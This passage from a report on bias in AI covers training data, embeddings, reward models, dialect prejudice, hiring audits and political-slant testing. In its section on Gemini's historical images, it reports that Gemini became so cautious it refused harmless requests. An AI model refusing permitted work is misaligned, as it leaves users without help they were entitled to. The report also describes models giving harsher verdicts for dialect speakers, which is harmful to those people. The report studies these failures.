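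Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also used names from an experiment in which employers invited applicants with white-sounding names to interview 50% more often than applicants with Black-sounding names and identical CVs. The white-sounding names were again closer to pleasant words, with an effect size of 1.50. This comparison uses closeness to pleasant words as a proxy for being invited to interview. Blodgett and colleagues criticise the same kind of inference, from word associations to how opportunities are allocated.

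Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also used the test's methods to recover accurate information about the proportion of women in particular occupations. An embedding that linked no occupation with either sex would pass a test for stereotypes but contain less information about the labour market. The researchers conclude that an algorithm can't separate prejudice from other regularities in language, since a regularity is prejudiced because of the harm it does.

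Dodge and colleagues looked for a connection between bias in a corpus and bias in a model trained on it. They gave 294,000 questions to a question-answering system built on T5. For example, the system had to say which of two women, one Arab and one Jewish, was a bad driver. "Jewish" was among the ethnicities the system treated most favourably and "Arab" among those it treated least favourably. In C4, T5's training corpus, 73.2% of the emotionally loaded words in paragraphs mentioning "Jewish" were positive, compared with 65.7% for "Arab". The gap was smaller in the corpus's *New York Times* articles and absent in those from Al Jazeera, so it depends on which websites are included. They note that they haven't shown that the text caused the system's answers, which would require retraining the model on altered text.

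### Filters that remove a group's text

Developers filter web text to remove junk, pornography and abuse. The C4 corpus excludes every document containing any word on a list originally compiled to keep rude suggestions out of a search engine. Dodge and colleagues compared C4 with a version made without this filter.

| Variety of English | Documents the word list removed |
|---|---|
| African American English | 42% |
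| Hispanic-aligned | 32% |
| Other | 7.2% |
| White-aligned | 6.2% |

Only about 31% of the deleted documents belonged to clusters that were largely sexual. Others concerned medicine, science, law and politics. Documents that mentioned sexual orientation were especially likely to be deleted. In a sample of 50 deleted documents containing the word "lesbian", 22% were neither offensive nor sexual, as were 36% in a sample of 50 containing "gay". Several of these discussed same-sex marriage.

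By these figures, filtering with the word list reduced the already small share of documents in African American English from about 0.11% to 0.07%. A model can learn about gay people, for example, only from the pages that remain. Those may include hostile ones, because people can be hateful without using a listed word.

A more recent audit found that the same list still flags mentions of some groups more often than others. In *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models*, Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues (2026) ran four filters on English pages from a 2024 crawl and compared the sentences that at least one filter had flagged. Of these, the C4 list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. For women and men, the figures were 61.4% and 47.3%. A list of racist and misogynist slurs flagged transgender mentions less often than cisgender ones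 (3.5% against 5.7%), because it lacks the relevant vocabulary.

Every sentence in the comparison had already triggered at least one filter, so these percentages don't give the share of all mentions that a developer would delete. Two linguistics students also judged 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of what the filters flagged. But the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed, and two students can't represent the public.

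Similar errors occur when people use the finished product. Stranisci and colleagues found that three programs that screen chatbots' inputs and outputs disproportionately flagged transgender people and women. *Not Safe for All* (2026) found that some safety filters in image generators misclassify features of minority dialects as toxic content. Misspelt standard English had little effect, which suggests that the filters were reacting to the dialects and not just to unfamiliar text.

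### Judgements in captions and labels

An image generator learns how to depict a word from pictures captioned with it. If people mostly put "thief" under pictures of men from one ethnic group, the generator learns to draw thieves as men from that group. Explicit labels can have the same effect. ImageNet, a collection of labelled pictures, is known for problematic categories of people.

In *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025) used software to label the apparent sex and ethnicity of nearly 200 million people in an earlier LAION collection. They then retrieved the pictures whose captions contained any of 63 crime-related words and compared the people in them with those in the whole collection.

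| Group | Change in the group's share among crime captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern people | +206% |
| Black people | +51% |
| White people | −22% |
| East Asian people | −22% |

Captions were also negative more often for men (33%) than for women (21%), and most often for Middle Eastern people (40%). Some of these captions presumably come from accurate news reports. A generator has no access to the reasons photographers and editors chose those stories, so it learns the association whether or not the reports are accurate.

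The same researchers tested how much of this reaches the models. They took thousands of words for kinds of people, such as "sailor" or "homeowner", and compared women's share of the captioned pictures with their share of the pictures generated by two early versions of Stable Diffusion. A linear fit explained about 64% of the variation between words in women's share of the generated pictures. This figure measures how well the captioned pictures predict which words lean male or female, but it doesn't show whether the models exaggerate the skew, because a model that shifted every word 20 points towards men could score just as well. The results for ethnicity were inconclusive because too few captions paired these words with people who weren't white.

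Captions also introduce bias through what they leave out. People tend to mention a person's sex when it surprises them. In LAION, 68% of captions for pictures of female mechanics mention the person's sex, compared with 30% for male mechanics (Seshadri, Singh and Elazar, 2023, *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*). Pictures captioned "mechanic" with no mention of sex therefore show men even more often than pictures of mechanics in general.

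### Measuring amplification

Bias amplification is a skew in the output that is larger than the matching skew in the training data. The term gained currency through Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2017), in *Men Also Like Shopping*, who studied software that recognises what people in pictures are doing. They counted how often each activity involved a man or a woman and calculated

bias score = pictures of the activity with that sex / all pictures of the activity with a man or woman

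amplification = average over activities of (majority sex's score in the predictions − its score in the training data)

Women did the cooking in 66% of the training pictures and in 84% of the software's predictions, an increase of 18 percentage points. (The figures of 33% and 68% in the paper's abstract are the gaps between women's and men's shares.) The average increase was 5.0 points across activities and 3.6 points in a second task, object recognition.

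Recognition software trained for accuracy can amplify a skew in its training data. Suppose 67% of the cooks in a set of pictures are women, and the software can identify the cook's sex in half of the pictures. In the other half it always predicts "woman", which is correct about two times in three. It then labels 0.5 × 67% + 0.5 × 100% = 83.5% of the cooks as women. Zhao and colleagues reduced this amplification by requiring the predictions as a whole to stay close to the training proportions. Amplification fell by 40.5% for activities and 47.5% for objects, with almost no loss of accuracy. However, the method preserves the skew in the training data, so even if it removed all the amplification, about two-thirds of the cooks would still be labelled as women.

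Generators normally choose at random according to their probabilities, so this explanation doesn't apply directly, although a low temperature has a similar effect on text. In 2023, teams led by Federico Bianchi and Sasha Luccioni studied how image generators depict occupations, using prompts that named a job but no sex. Bianchi's team judged amplification against real-world statistics and, according to Seshadri and colleagues, found that stereotypes persisted even when the prompt asked for the opposite.

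Seshadri and colleagues instead compared Stable Diffusion's pictures with its training data. They covered 62 occupations, generated 500 pictures for each of four prompts per occupation, and calculated

amplification = |women's share of output − 50| − |women's share of training pictures − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures and 10% in the output. The gap from an even split therefore grew from 25 to 40 points, an amplification of 15 points. But prompts like "a photo of the face of an engineer" don't mention sex, and among training pictures whose captions don't mention it either, women's share was also 10%. Compared with those pictures, the output shows no amplification. The table shows the average for all occupations in version 1.4 of the model.

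| Training captions used in the comparison | Amplification, in points |
|---|---|
| All captions that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Captions that don't mention sex | 8.66 |
| Captions worded most like the prompts | 6.76 |
| Captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
| Original captions, reused as the prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure slightly understates the model's amplification because many of the reused captions state the person's sex, which the model then draws correctly 98% of the time. For reused captions that don't state it, amplification was 2.05 points. Some amplification also remained unexplained for two of the four prompts in the fourth row. Even so, most of the original 12.57 points came from comparing dissimilar texts.

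This finding concerns the cause of the skew and doesn't make the output any less skewed. A request for an engineer still produces a man nine times in ten. Small changes in wording also have a large effect. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "a photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Any figure for a generator's bias therefore depends on the prompts used to measure it. These figures also describe versions of Stable Diffusion that developers replaced long ago.

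### What a picture of "a doctor" should look like

Suppose an image generator draws a man in 80 of 100 pictures of "a doctor". Men appear in 70% of the training pictures of doctors and in 80% of those whose captions don't mention sex. In the user's country, 55% of doctors are men. The generator's share of men is then 10 percentage points higher than in all the training pictures of doctors, the same as in those whose captions don't mention sex, 25 points higher than among the country's doctors and 30 points higher than an even split.

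Comparing a model's output with its training data is the right way to find out whether a bias comes from the model or the corpus. The training data are a poor target for the output, though, because the proportions in a corpus, such as 70% of doctors being male, depend on which pages a crawler happened to find and which ones a filter deleted, not on anyone's decision about what the proportions should be.

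The actual workforce is a better standard for judging generated pictures of doctors, since users may take the pictures as evidence of what doctors are like. But the share of men among doctors varies by country and year, and most prompts specify neither. A workforce can also reflect past exclusion. Posters that match the profession as it was when older doctors trained would be of little use to a medical school that wants to attract more women.

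An even split is easy to check and doesn't require choosing a country as the reference. It works less well for ethnicity. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues use a baseline of about 16% for each of six racial groups, which would be a strange target for pictures of doctors in Japan. An even split also fails when the prompt specifies a setting. For example, women did not make up half the surgeons at a London hospital in 1850. Gemini generated images of racially diverse Nazis because it varied people regardless of the facts.

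The choice between accurate and balanced images is easier if it depends on the prompt. If the prompt gives a place and time, users can reasonably expect the image to match that setting. If it asks only for a doctor, there is no fact to get wrong, and an even mix of men and women at least doesn't suggest that doctors are male. Developers who adopt this rule still have to decide how to handle prompts that only hint at a setting.

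### More data, new weights and swapped words

Collecting more data helps when a group is underrepresented and the new data is about that group, but enlarging a corpus from the same sources keeps the same proportions. Dominguez-Catena and colleagues found that the multilingual half of LAION-5B was somewhat more racially diverse than the English half but also more male. Girrbach and colleagues cite two earlier audits in which models trained on a LAION collection of two billion images were more biased than models trained on the collection of 400 million.

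Developers can also generate text in languages that have little of it, but the generated text can introduce bias. *BhashaKritika* (2025) did this for Indian languages and checked the Hindi text for bias. It found high gender bias in four of seven writing styles, with stories the worst.

Reweighting makes some examples count more during training. Suppose half of the captions in the engineer example mention sex, and women appear in 25% of all the pictures but only 10% of those whose captions don't mention sex. A developer could balance the whole collection by counting each picture of a woman three times, but women would still make up only 25% of that subset. If the generator follows those captions, as Seshadri and colleagues' results suggest, a request for "an engineer" would still produce three men for every woman. Balancing the subset would require a weight of nine. As with large weights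 in corrected click logs, a few examples would then have too much influence, and a handful of women's faces would largely determine how the generator depicts female engineers.

A developer also needs to know who is in each picture before assigning weights. Girrbach and colleagues provide labels with this information for LAION-400M, but they leave controlled experiments on ethnicity with rebalanced data to future work.

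For text, developers can add a copy of each sentence with the group terms swapped, such as "the doctor finished her shift" alongside "the doctor finished his shift". If "doctor" appears with "he" 80 times and "she" 20 times, it appears with each 100 times after swapping. This removes the direct association without discarding any data. However, it works only for words on the developer's list, and a story about a doctor called Robert who plays rugby keeps most of its gender cues after the pronouns change. Swapping can also make true sentences false, such as one explaining that the US draft has applied to men and not to women. Training on both versions then gives a model weaker evidence of a real distinction. In languages such as Spanish, the swap must also change articles and adjectives.

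### Changing the filters

Dodge and colleagues recommend dropping word lists. One alternative is a classifier that scores the whole text, and the choice makes a large difference. Of the flagged sentences mentioning Central Americans in Stranisci and colleagues' audit, the C4 word list had flagged 99.3%, while the classifier used for Dolma, an open corpus, had flagged 8.1%.

Loosening a filter lets through some of the text it was meant to remove. Stranisci and colleagues cite earlier research in which filtering out toxic text made a model less likely to produce unsafe output but lowered its scores on standard benchmarks. The existing filters already miss a good deal, since one of the screening programs found nearly 3,000 toxic or demeaning sentences that all four filters had passed.

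People also disagree about what filters should remove. The two students marked some adverts for sex work for removal because they objectified women, but marked others to keep because sex workers would otherwise disappear from the data. Stranisci and colleagues suggest that developers publish how often each filter flags each group. This wouldn't settle such cases, but it would make the losses visible.

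Developers can avoid some filtering by starting from better sources. The Dutch *GPT-NL Public Corpus* (2026) mostly uses curated and moderated material instead of sites like Reddit, which its developers hope will reduce harmful bias. This probably leaves the corpus with less informal writing, where minority dialects are most common.

### Removing a direction from embeddings

Instead of changing the text, researchers have tried to remove stereotypes from what a model learned. The best-known method starts by subtracting the vector for "she" from the vector for "he", which gives a "gender direction". A word's bias is its projection on that direction, and the method sets the projection to zero for every word that isn't gendered by definition:

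new vector = old vector − (old vector · d) × d

where d is the gender direction, scaled to length one. Afterwards "nurse" is no closer to "she" than to "he".

Gonen and Goldberg (2019), in *Lipstick on a Pig*, showed that removing the gender direction from word embeddings hides most of the bias instead of eliminating it. Suppose each word is represented by two numbers, and the first is its position along the gender direction. "Nurse" is at (−0.6, 0.7), "receptionist" at (−0.5, 0.6) and "captain" at (0.6, −0.5). Setting the first number to zero leaves 0.7, 0.6 and −0.5. The two stereotypically female jobs are still close together and far from "captain", because the second number carried much of the same information.

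Gonen and Goldberg found this pattern in real embeddings. They used software to sort the 500 most male-leaning and 500 most female-leaning words into two clusters without labels. They also trained a classifier on 1,000 strongly gendered words and used it to predict the original leaning of 4,000 others. Random guessing would score 50%.

| Test | Before removal | After removal |
|---|---|---|
| Clusters that match the words' original leaning | 99.9% | 92.5% |
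| Correct guesses by the classifier | 98.3% | 88.9% |

A second method, which confines gender to one number during training and then discards that number, did no better on the classifier test (96.5% after removal).

Some words, such as "nurse" and "receptionist", would stay together for reasons other than gender bias, since both jobs are found in clinics. The tests also used the most gendered words in the vocabulary, so their results don't describe an average word. But a program that screens CVs could still learn to prefer one cluster of words over the other without using "he" or "she". The method had passed its inventors' test because that test measured bias by the same projection the method removed.

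### What EU law requires of training data

The European Union's AI Act regulates the quality of training data mainly for "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Article 10 requires developers to use data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. They must also look for biases that could endanger health, safety or fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination, and take steps to prevent them. Whether data meet these requirements depends on the system's purpose and the people it will be used on, so a hiring tool for Portugal needs data that suit Portuguese applicants. The article doesn't require equal numbers from every group.

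Developers of standalone high-risk systems have until 2 December 2027 to comply with the EU AI Act's data obligations. An amending regulation this year postponed the deadline by 16 months but left the obligations unchanged, according to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027*. The legal scholar Vera Lúcia Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and argues that the amendments mostly gave the EU more time.

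An ordinary chatbot or image generator isn't a high-risk system under the EU AI Act, so Article 10 doesn't govern how it depicts doctors. Developers of general-purpose models must publish a summary of the content they trained on. The summary can help auditors find out where the material came from, but the requirement doesn't set targets for which people the material should include.

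## Bias from human feedback, instructions and corrections

The stages after pretraining on web text can add a new bias to a model, hide an existing one from the usual tests, or reverse its direction.

### What a reward model learns from comparisons

A reward model learns from people's choices between two answers to the same request. The usual assumption, known as the Bradley-Terry model, is that the choice depends only on the difference between the answers' scores:

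P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

Training adjusts the scores to minimise

loss = −average over comparisons of log P(chosen answer preferred to rejected answer)

If 75% of raters prefer answer A to answer B, the loss is lowest when A's score is 1.10 higher than B's. The formula doesn't include raters' reasons, so an answer's score rises whether they chose it because it was accurate, because it was polite or because it sounded like them.

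Developers then train the language model to maximise

average score − β × (distance from the original model)

where the distance measures how far the model's probabilities have moved, and a small β lets them move further. For any two answers, the best solution multiplies the original odds of A against B by e^(score difference / β).

Who is on the panel matters a great deal. Suppose 90% of one social group and 20% of another prefer answer A to answer B, and the original model gives both equally often.

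| Panel | Raters who prefer A | Score difference | A's share after tuning, β = 1 | A's share after tuning, β = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% first group, 30% second | 69% | 0.80 | 69% | 98% |
| Half and half | 55% | 0.20 | 55% | 73% |

With the first panel and β = 0.2, 31% of raters prefer B, but the tuned model gives it only 2% of the time.

Written guidelines affect the scores by changing what raters choose. If a company tells raters to prefer "professional" language, answers in a dialect they consider unprofessional will score lower, even if the raters have nothing against its speakers. *Rejected Dialects* (Mire, Aysola et al., 2025) tested reward models on matching texts in African American and mainstream white varieties of English. The models were on average 4% less accurate at predicting human preferences for the African American texts, and often gave them lower scores than their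 mainstream equivalents.

### Why tuned models repeat themselves

Raters also tend to like what is familiar. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Verbalized Sampling*, call this "typicality bias". They took 6,874 pairs of answers from a dataset of human ratings, choosing pairs that raters had judged equally correct. Within these pairs, raters tended to find an answer more helpful if a model without feedback training considered it more probable. The researchers express this as

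score = true usefulness + α × log(original probability)

and estimate α at 0.57 or 0.65, depending on which model supplies the probabilities. Putting this score into the training objective gives, for equally useful answers,

tuned probability ∝ (original probability)^γ, where γ = 1 + α / β

The symbol ∝ means "proportional to". Since α is positive, the power γ is above one, so common answers become more common, much as they do at a low temperature. If α equals β, the power is 2. A model that originally made the engineer in a story a man 70% of the time and a woman 30% of the time would then produce 84% men and 16% women. A system that always chose the likeliest answer would produce 100% men. With sharpening, a user who asks often enough will still get a story about a woman.

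Unprejudiced raters who don't care about the engineer's sex could still produce this change by preferring the more conventional story each time.

The estimates of α aren't enough to determine how strongly any commercial model has sharpened its probabilities, because that also depends on β. They may also reflect more than a preference for familiar text, since two equally correct answers can differ in clarity, and the clearer one may be both more probable and more helpful.

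Other research supports the link with preference training. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) describes a study in which models kept their variety when trained on example answers but lost it when trained on comparisons. After training on comparisons, 40% to 79% of the questions in a test of truthfulness received answers that all meant the same thing. Example answers can cause repetition too. Researchers traced one model's repeated use of a character called Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its later training data. But *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) found that some models produce more varied output than the text they are meant to match, and that training on examples can correct both too much and too little variety.

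### Kind words about a group, harsh judgements of its dialect

Raters can only penalise prejudice that they notice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024), in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*, tested 12 versions of five language models with tweets in African American English and in standard English. Some tweets came in pairs with the same meaning, such as a pair beginning "I be so happy when I wake up" and "I am so happy when I wake up". They inserted each tweet into a prompt that did not mention race, like "a person who says this tends to be", and measured the probability of adjectives such as "intelligent" and "lazy".

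They also asked the models about African Americans directly. To see what human feedback changed, they compared GPT-3, which was trained without it, with its successor GPT-3.5. The table shows how favourable the models' strongest associations were, from −2 (very negative) to 2 (very positive).

| Subject of the prompt | GPT-3 | GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|
| African Americans, by name | 0.22 | 1.05 |
| Speakers of African American English, race not mentioned | −1.15 | −1.03 |

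Only the first change was statistically significant. Larger models also showed less open prejudice than smaller ones but more prejudice against the dialect.

The associations affected decisions in hypothetical trials where the only evidence was a tweet by the defendant. Across the models, the conviction rate was 68.7% for tweets in African American English and 62.1% for tweets in standard English. When the prompt stated that the defendant had committed murder, the models chose death over life imprisonment in 27.7% of cases with African American English and 22.8% with standard English. These figures don't predict the gap in real use, where a model would have more evidence than a single tweet.

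Hofmann and colleagues suggest that developers know about open racism and remove it, but that common feedback datasets contain no examples that teach models to treat dialects equally. This fits the reward formula, since training on comparisons that never involve dialect is unlikely to change a model's associations with dialect. GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 may differ in other ways, though, so comparing them doesn't isolate the effect of feedback.

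In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (2026), Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4-series model rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits. Each pair had a dialect version and a standard version, and all three models rated the standard versions more favourably. The difference was moderate for how articulate the tweets were (0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations) and negligible for determination. The gaps mostly grew when a model saw both versions at once, by an average of 52% for DeepSeek-V3. A program that ranks job applicants against each other may therefore be more biased than tests of one text at a time suggest.

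Naming the dialects made the side-by-side gaps even larger for two of the models. Hofmann and colleagues found that explicit mentions drew favourable answers, but they had named a racial group rather than a dialect. Developers may have trained models to describe Black people favourably without training them to do the same for African American English.

In *Dialect vs Demographics*, Haq and Saldías (2026) found that Gemma 3 and Qwen 3 refused more requests when users said that they were Black. When the request was in dialect instead, refusals almost disappeared, but answers on sensitive topics such as politics and religion were more negative. The researchers think that safety training makes the models react mainly to explicit words. They wrote the dialect prompts with a language model's help, and one prompt, which starts with "Yo", signals informality as well as race. The study did not include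 the largest current models.

### A hiring skew that changed direction

Names are a more explicit signal than dialect, and newer models respond to them differently. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) asked 14 models whether to invite fictitious applicants to a phone interview. Each model judged 24,024 pairs of applicants for real job adverts. The applicants in each pair were identical except that one had a name typical of white Americans and the other a name typical of Black Americans. A similar test compared men with women.

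| Model | White minus Black invitation rate, in points | Male minus female invitation rate, in points |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo (2023) | +2.12 | +1.92 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04 | −2.12 |
| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67 | −0.18 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
| GPT-5.4-mini (2026) | −0.14 | +0.11 |

GPT-3.5-turbo favoured white names by slightly more than the 1.6-point gap found in a field experiment with large American employers. No model from 2024 or later significantly favoured white or male applicants. Several favoured Black or female applicants, with the largest gaps in Llama 3.1 8B (3.01 points for Black names) and Claude 3 Haiku (5.80 points for women). GPT-5.4-mini showed no significant gap on either test.

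By the standard of equal treatment, favouring Black names is as much a bias as favouring white ones. Gao and colleagues think that later training first reversed the skew and then removed it. But they tested only finished models, and only one from 2023, so they can't rule out other causes such as different web data. The result also doesn't conflict with the findings on dialect, because a hiring tool could favour an applicant for her name and still mark down her cover letter for its grammar.

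### Gemini's historical images

A correction can reduce one bias and create errors elsewhere, as happened with Google's Gemini. In February 2024, Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people because of errors such as depicting Nazis as racially diverse. Google executive Prabhakar Raghavan explained that the company had tuned the system to show a range of people but hadn't allowed for requests where a range was clearly wrong. The system had also become so cautious that it refused some harmless requests.

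An average score can hide this kind of failure. Suppose an image generator draws 90% of engineers as men, and a developer imposes an even split on every request. Judged against an even split, the error for engineers falls from 40 percentage points to zero. For medieval popes, the standard is the historical record, and the error rises from zero to 50 points. If a test contains 90 requests for engineers and 10 for popes, the average error falls from 36 points to 5, although half of the popes are now women. To catch the problem, the developer has to report the error separately for each kind of request.

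### Three ways to define political slant

Researchers have measured a model's political slant by giving it opinion questions, by asking users how slanted its answers seem, and by comparing how well it helps each side.

In a questionnaire test, researchers ask a model to agree or disagree with political statements and calculate its political position from the answers. By this standard, a model is unbiased if it lands in the centre as defined by the questionnaire. *On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* (2025) reviews such studies and reports that most leading models leaned left on polarised topics, from mildly to strongly. Tests using statements from voting-advice websites gave a similar result, with models favouring environmental protection and left-libertarian positions. Some models leaned right on particular topics, and a repeat of earlier tests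 found a smaller lean. OpenAI objects that multiple-choice tests cover only a narrow part of everyday use.

User ratings measure bias as users perceive it. Both Republicans and Democrats reported a left-leaning slant to Andrew Hall and his coauthors, according to the Stanford Graduate School of Business. This agreement makes it harder to dismiss the result as Republican oversensitivity, but users can still mistake an accurate answer for a slanted one if the facts favour one side.

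Paired prompts test whether a model responds equally well to equivalent requests from opposing sides, for example by asking it to argue for the Democrats' healthcare policy and then for the Republicans'. They don't measure the model's own opinions. A model that supports a carbon tax when asked would be scored as left-leaning on a questionnaire, but it would still count as even-handed on paired prompts if it wrote equally persuasive essays for and against the tax.

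### The companies' own tests

OpenAI's October 2025 test of political bias has about 500 questions, with five on each of 100 topics, ranging from strongly worded liberal to strongly worded conservative. A grading model checks answers for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying it, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering only one side, and refusing without good reason. Scores run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The worst scores for the older models o3 and GPT-4o were 0.138 and 0.107, and GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Models stayed close to objective on neutral questions, but were less objective on strongly worded liberal questions than on strongly worded conservative ones.

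OpenAI also estimated that less than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses showed signs of political bias. Most responses have nothing to do with politics, so this figure is a poor guide to how often the political ones are biased. If one response in 200 were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 2% of the political ones.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025) used 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. A Claude model graded whether the two answers to each pair were similarly helpful, detailed and well supported.

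| Model | Even-handed pairs |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 97% |
| Grok 4 | 96% |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 95% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 89% |
| Llama 4 | 66% |

The scores don't show which side a model favoured. The comparison is uneven, because Anthropic tested the Claude models, Grok and Llama with their system prompts but GPT-5 and Gemini without one. A model can also be even-handed without being balanced within each answer. Claude Opus 4.1 acknowledged opposing views in 46% of its answers and Sonnet 4.5 in 35%, although their even-handedness scores were almost the same.

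Using one company's model to grade its rivals invites suspicion, so Anthropic repeated part of the test with other graders. GPT-5 agreed with Claude Sonnet 4.5 on even-handedness in 92% of cases, while human graders in a similar exercise agreed in only 85%. Agreement between the models shows that they apply the instructions consistently, but they could share the same slant. Both companies tested mainly American politics in English, and their scores are for models they have since replaced.

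### How reward models contribute to the slant

Some of the slant may come from reward models. *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models* (2024) tested three public reward models on pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, and all three scored the left-leaning ones higher. Because these models had learned from subjective preferences, the researchers then trained new ones on true and false statements, excluding the explicitly political material they identified. In 11 of 12 cases, the new models still generally scored left-leaning statements higher.

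This suggests that raters' party loyalties aren't the only cause. The underlying language models may have already learned a slant from web text, or true statements and left-leaning ones may often share a style. The experiment measured only reward scores, so it doesn't show how much of a finished chatbot's slant comes from this stage.

*On the Inevitability of Left-Leaning Political Bias in Aligned Language Models* argues that models trained to behave well will unavoidably lean left. That may be true of the opinions models give on questionnaires, but the high scores on Anthropic's paired prompts show that trained models can still help both sides about equally.

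### The US order on "woke AI"

The White House's *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government* (2025), an executive order that President Trump signed on 23 July, made neutrality a condition for selling language models to federal agencies. Models must be truthful when users seek facts and must be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". Developers may not intentionally build in partisan or ideological judgements unless the user asks for them or can readily see them, and this second exception makes the rule partly a disclosure requirement.

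*Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (Vought, 2025) told agencies how to apply the order and gave them until March 2026 to update their purchasing policies. Sellers must provide documents such as a usage policy and a summary of the model's training and risks, along with a way for users to report violations. Agencies can also ask for the results of bias tests, such as tests with paired political prompts, but the memo sets no passing score. It expires in December 2027 unless the budget office extends it.

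The order is still in force, though agencies apply it differently. Harper (2026), in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements*, reports that a Pentagon memo of 20 October 2026 calls compliance mandatory and supplies template contract terms. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the government, has softened its wording. Will (2026), in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*, reports that the agency's new contract clause, effective from 19 October, drops the ban on partisan judgements and most references to "unbiased AI principles". Contractors must instead make "reasonable efforts" to have models answer factually. The government keeps the right to test models for "unsolicited ideological content" and to suspend them at any time.

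The order's supporters argue that built-in social agendas make the AI answers Americans rely on less accurate. The order cites an AI model that changed the race or sex of historical figures, an apparent reference to Gemini. That example supports the demand for truthfulness, because historical records can settle facts such as who was pope, but it doesn't help define neutrality on questions such as abortion, where people disagree about values. The order also calls diversity, equity and inclusion an ideological dogma, which is itself a position in a political dispute. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, described diversity, equity and inclusion as the order's main target, according to Axios' *White House issues federal agency guidance against "woke" AI* (2025).

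Critics consider the neutrality requirement too vague to enforce fairly. In *‘Hallelujah’: Stakeholders react with praise and concern to GSA AI acquisitions clause* (Will, 2026), the procurement scholar Jessica Tillipman calls it technically and contractually unworkable. Corynne McSherry of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, supports testing models for bias but objects that "ideological content" means different things to different people. She worries that officials could use the phrase to exclude companies whose models produce answers those officials dislike. Hickok (2026) instead criticizes the budget office's memo for letting sellers evaluate themselves.

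The companies' tests show that some forms of neutrality can be measured once someone has defined them. But a seller could cite a high score on paired prompts while an official cited a questionnaire on which the same model's answers leaned left, and the order doesn't specify which result should count.

### Measured effects of the remedies

Recruiting more varied raters can correct a panel's composition. In the example with two groups, changing the panel from 70/30 to 50/50 reduced answer A's share from 98% to 73%. But a single reward score still averages the groups' preferences, so it can't give each group the answer that group prefers. Neither a more varied panel nor more comparisons from similar raters would remove a preference for familiar text that most people share. The case for recruiting varied raters rests more on such reasoning than on measured results.

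Developers can also write down principles and reward a model for following them. Since early 2024, Anthropic has trained Claude to have traits such as answering in a way that nobody could identify as conservative or liberal. It hasn't published scores for an otherwise identical model without this training, so the effect is unknown. OpenAI's 30% improvement also can't be attributed to any one change, because GPT-5 differed from earlier models in many ways.

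Kondapally and colleagues tested a narrower kind of training, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned to give both versions of a tweet the score it had originally given the standard one. When the model rated the versions separately, the gap between their scores shrank for about half of the traits and grew for others. Results were also mixed when it saw the versions side by side. Telling models to rate fairly reduced the side-by-side gaps, but the effect varied with the wording and from run to run.

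System prompts are easier to change than training. Anthropic reports that they can noticeably affect even-handedness, but gives no figure. Hall and his coauthors found that many models could be prompted to take a more neutral stance, and that more users trusted the result. But Wang and colleagues, who measured difference awareness, found that a broad instruction to be unbiased can do harm.

The best-measured remedy for lost variety is what Zhang and colleagues call verbalized sampling. The user asks for five stories with their probabilities instead of one story, and the system picks among them. This works because the most typical reply to a request for a range of stories is a varied list. In creative writing, the method made outputs 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as those from a direct request and raised human ratings by 25.7%. It recovered about two-thirds of the diversity the model had before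 tuning, without reducing factual accuracy or safety in the researchers' tests.

The method restores the original proportions, whether or not they are fair. Direct requests to name a US state kept producing California and Texas, while verbalized sampling came close to the frequencies in a web corpus. In the engineer example, undoing the sharpening completely would raise women's share from 16% to 30%, which still reflects the stereotype in the corpus.

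A developer who wants a different proportion has to specify it. Sakana AI's *String Seed of Thought* describes a prompt that makes a model write a random string of characters and use it to choose an answer. With some reasoning models, the results came close to true random sampling from the probabilities the user set. A developer could use this to make half of the engineers women, or to match women's share of the profession in a given country.

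## When a language model makes the recommendation

Companies increasingly build language models into recommenders, so stereotypes from web text and tendencies learned from human feedback can now influence which products, films and restaurants people see. The older problems with click logs remain, because most of these systems still learn from those logs or read pages ordered by a conventional ranking system. The language model's role in the recommender affects which biases enter.

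### Three uses and their inherited biases

A language model can support an ordinary recommender by captioning pictures, labelling products, expanding searches or turning descriptions into vectors. The recommender still matches items to users as before and keeps the usual biases of its log, while the language model adds stereotypes from its own training. If the language model labels a rucksack as menswear, the recommender may show it to fewer women, and the log will then contain few clicks by women as evidence against the label.

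A transformer can also generate the recommended item directly. As Han, Hu and Zhang (2026), in *LLM Biases*, explain, each item gets a code of one or more tokens, a bit like a library shelfmark, and similar items can share parts of their codes. The model reads the codes of items the user has clicked on and predicts the next code one token at a time:

P(item | history) = P(first token | history) × P(second token | history and first token) × …

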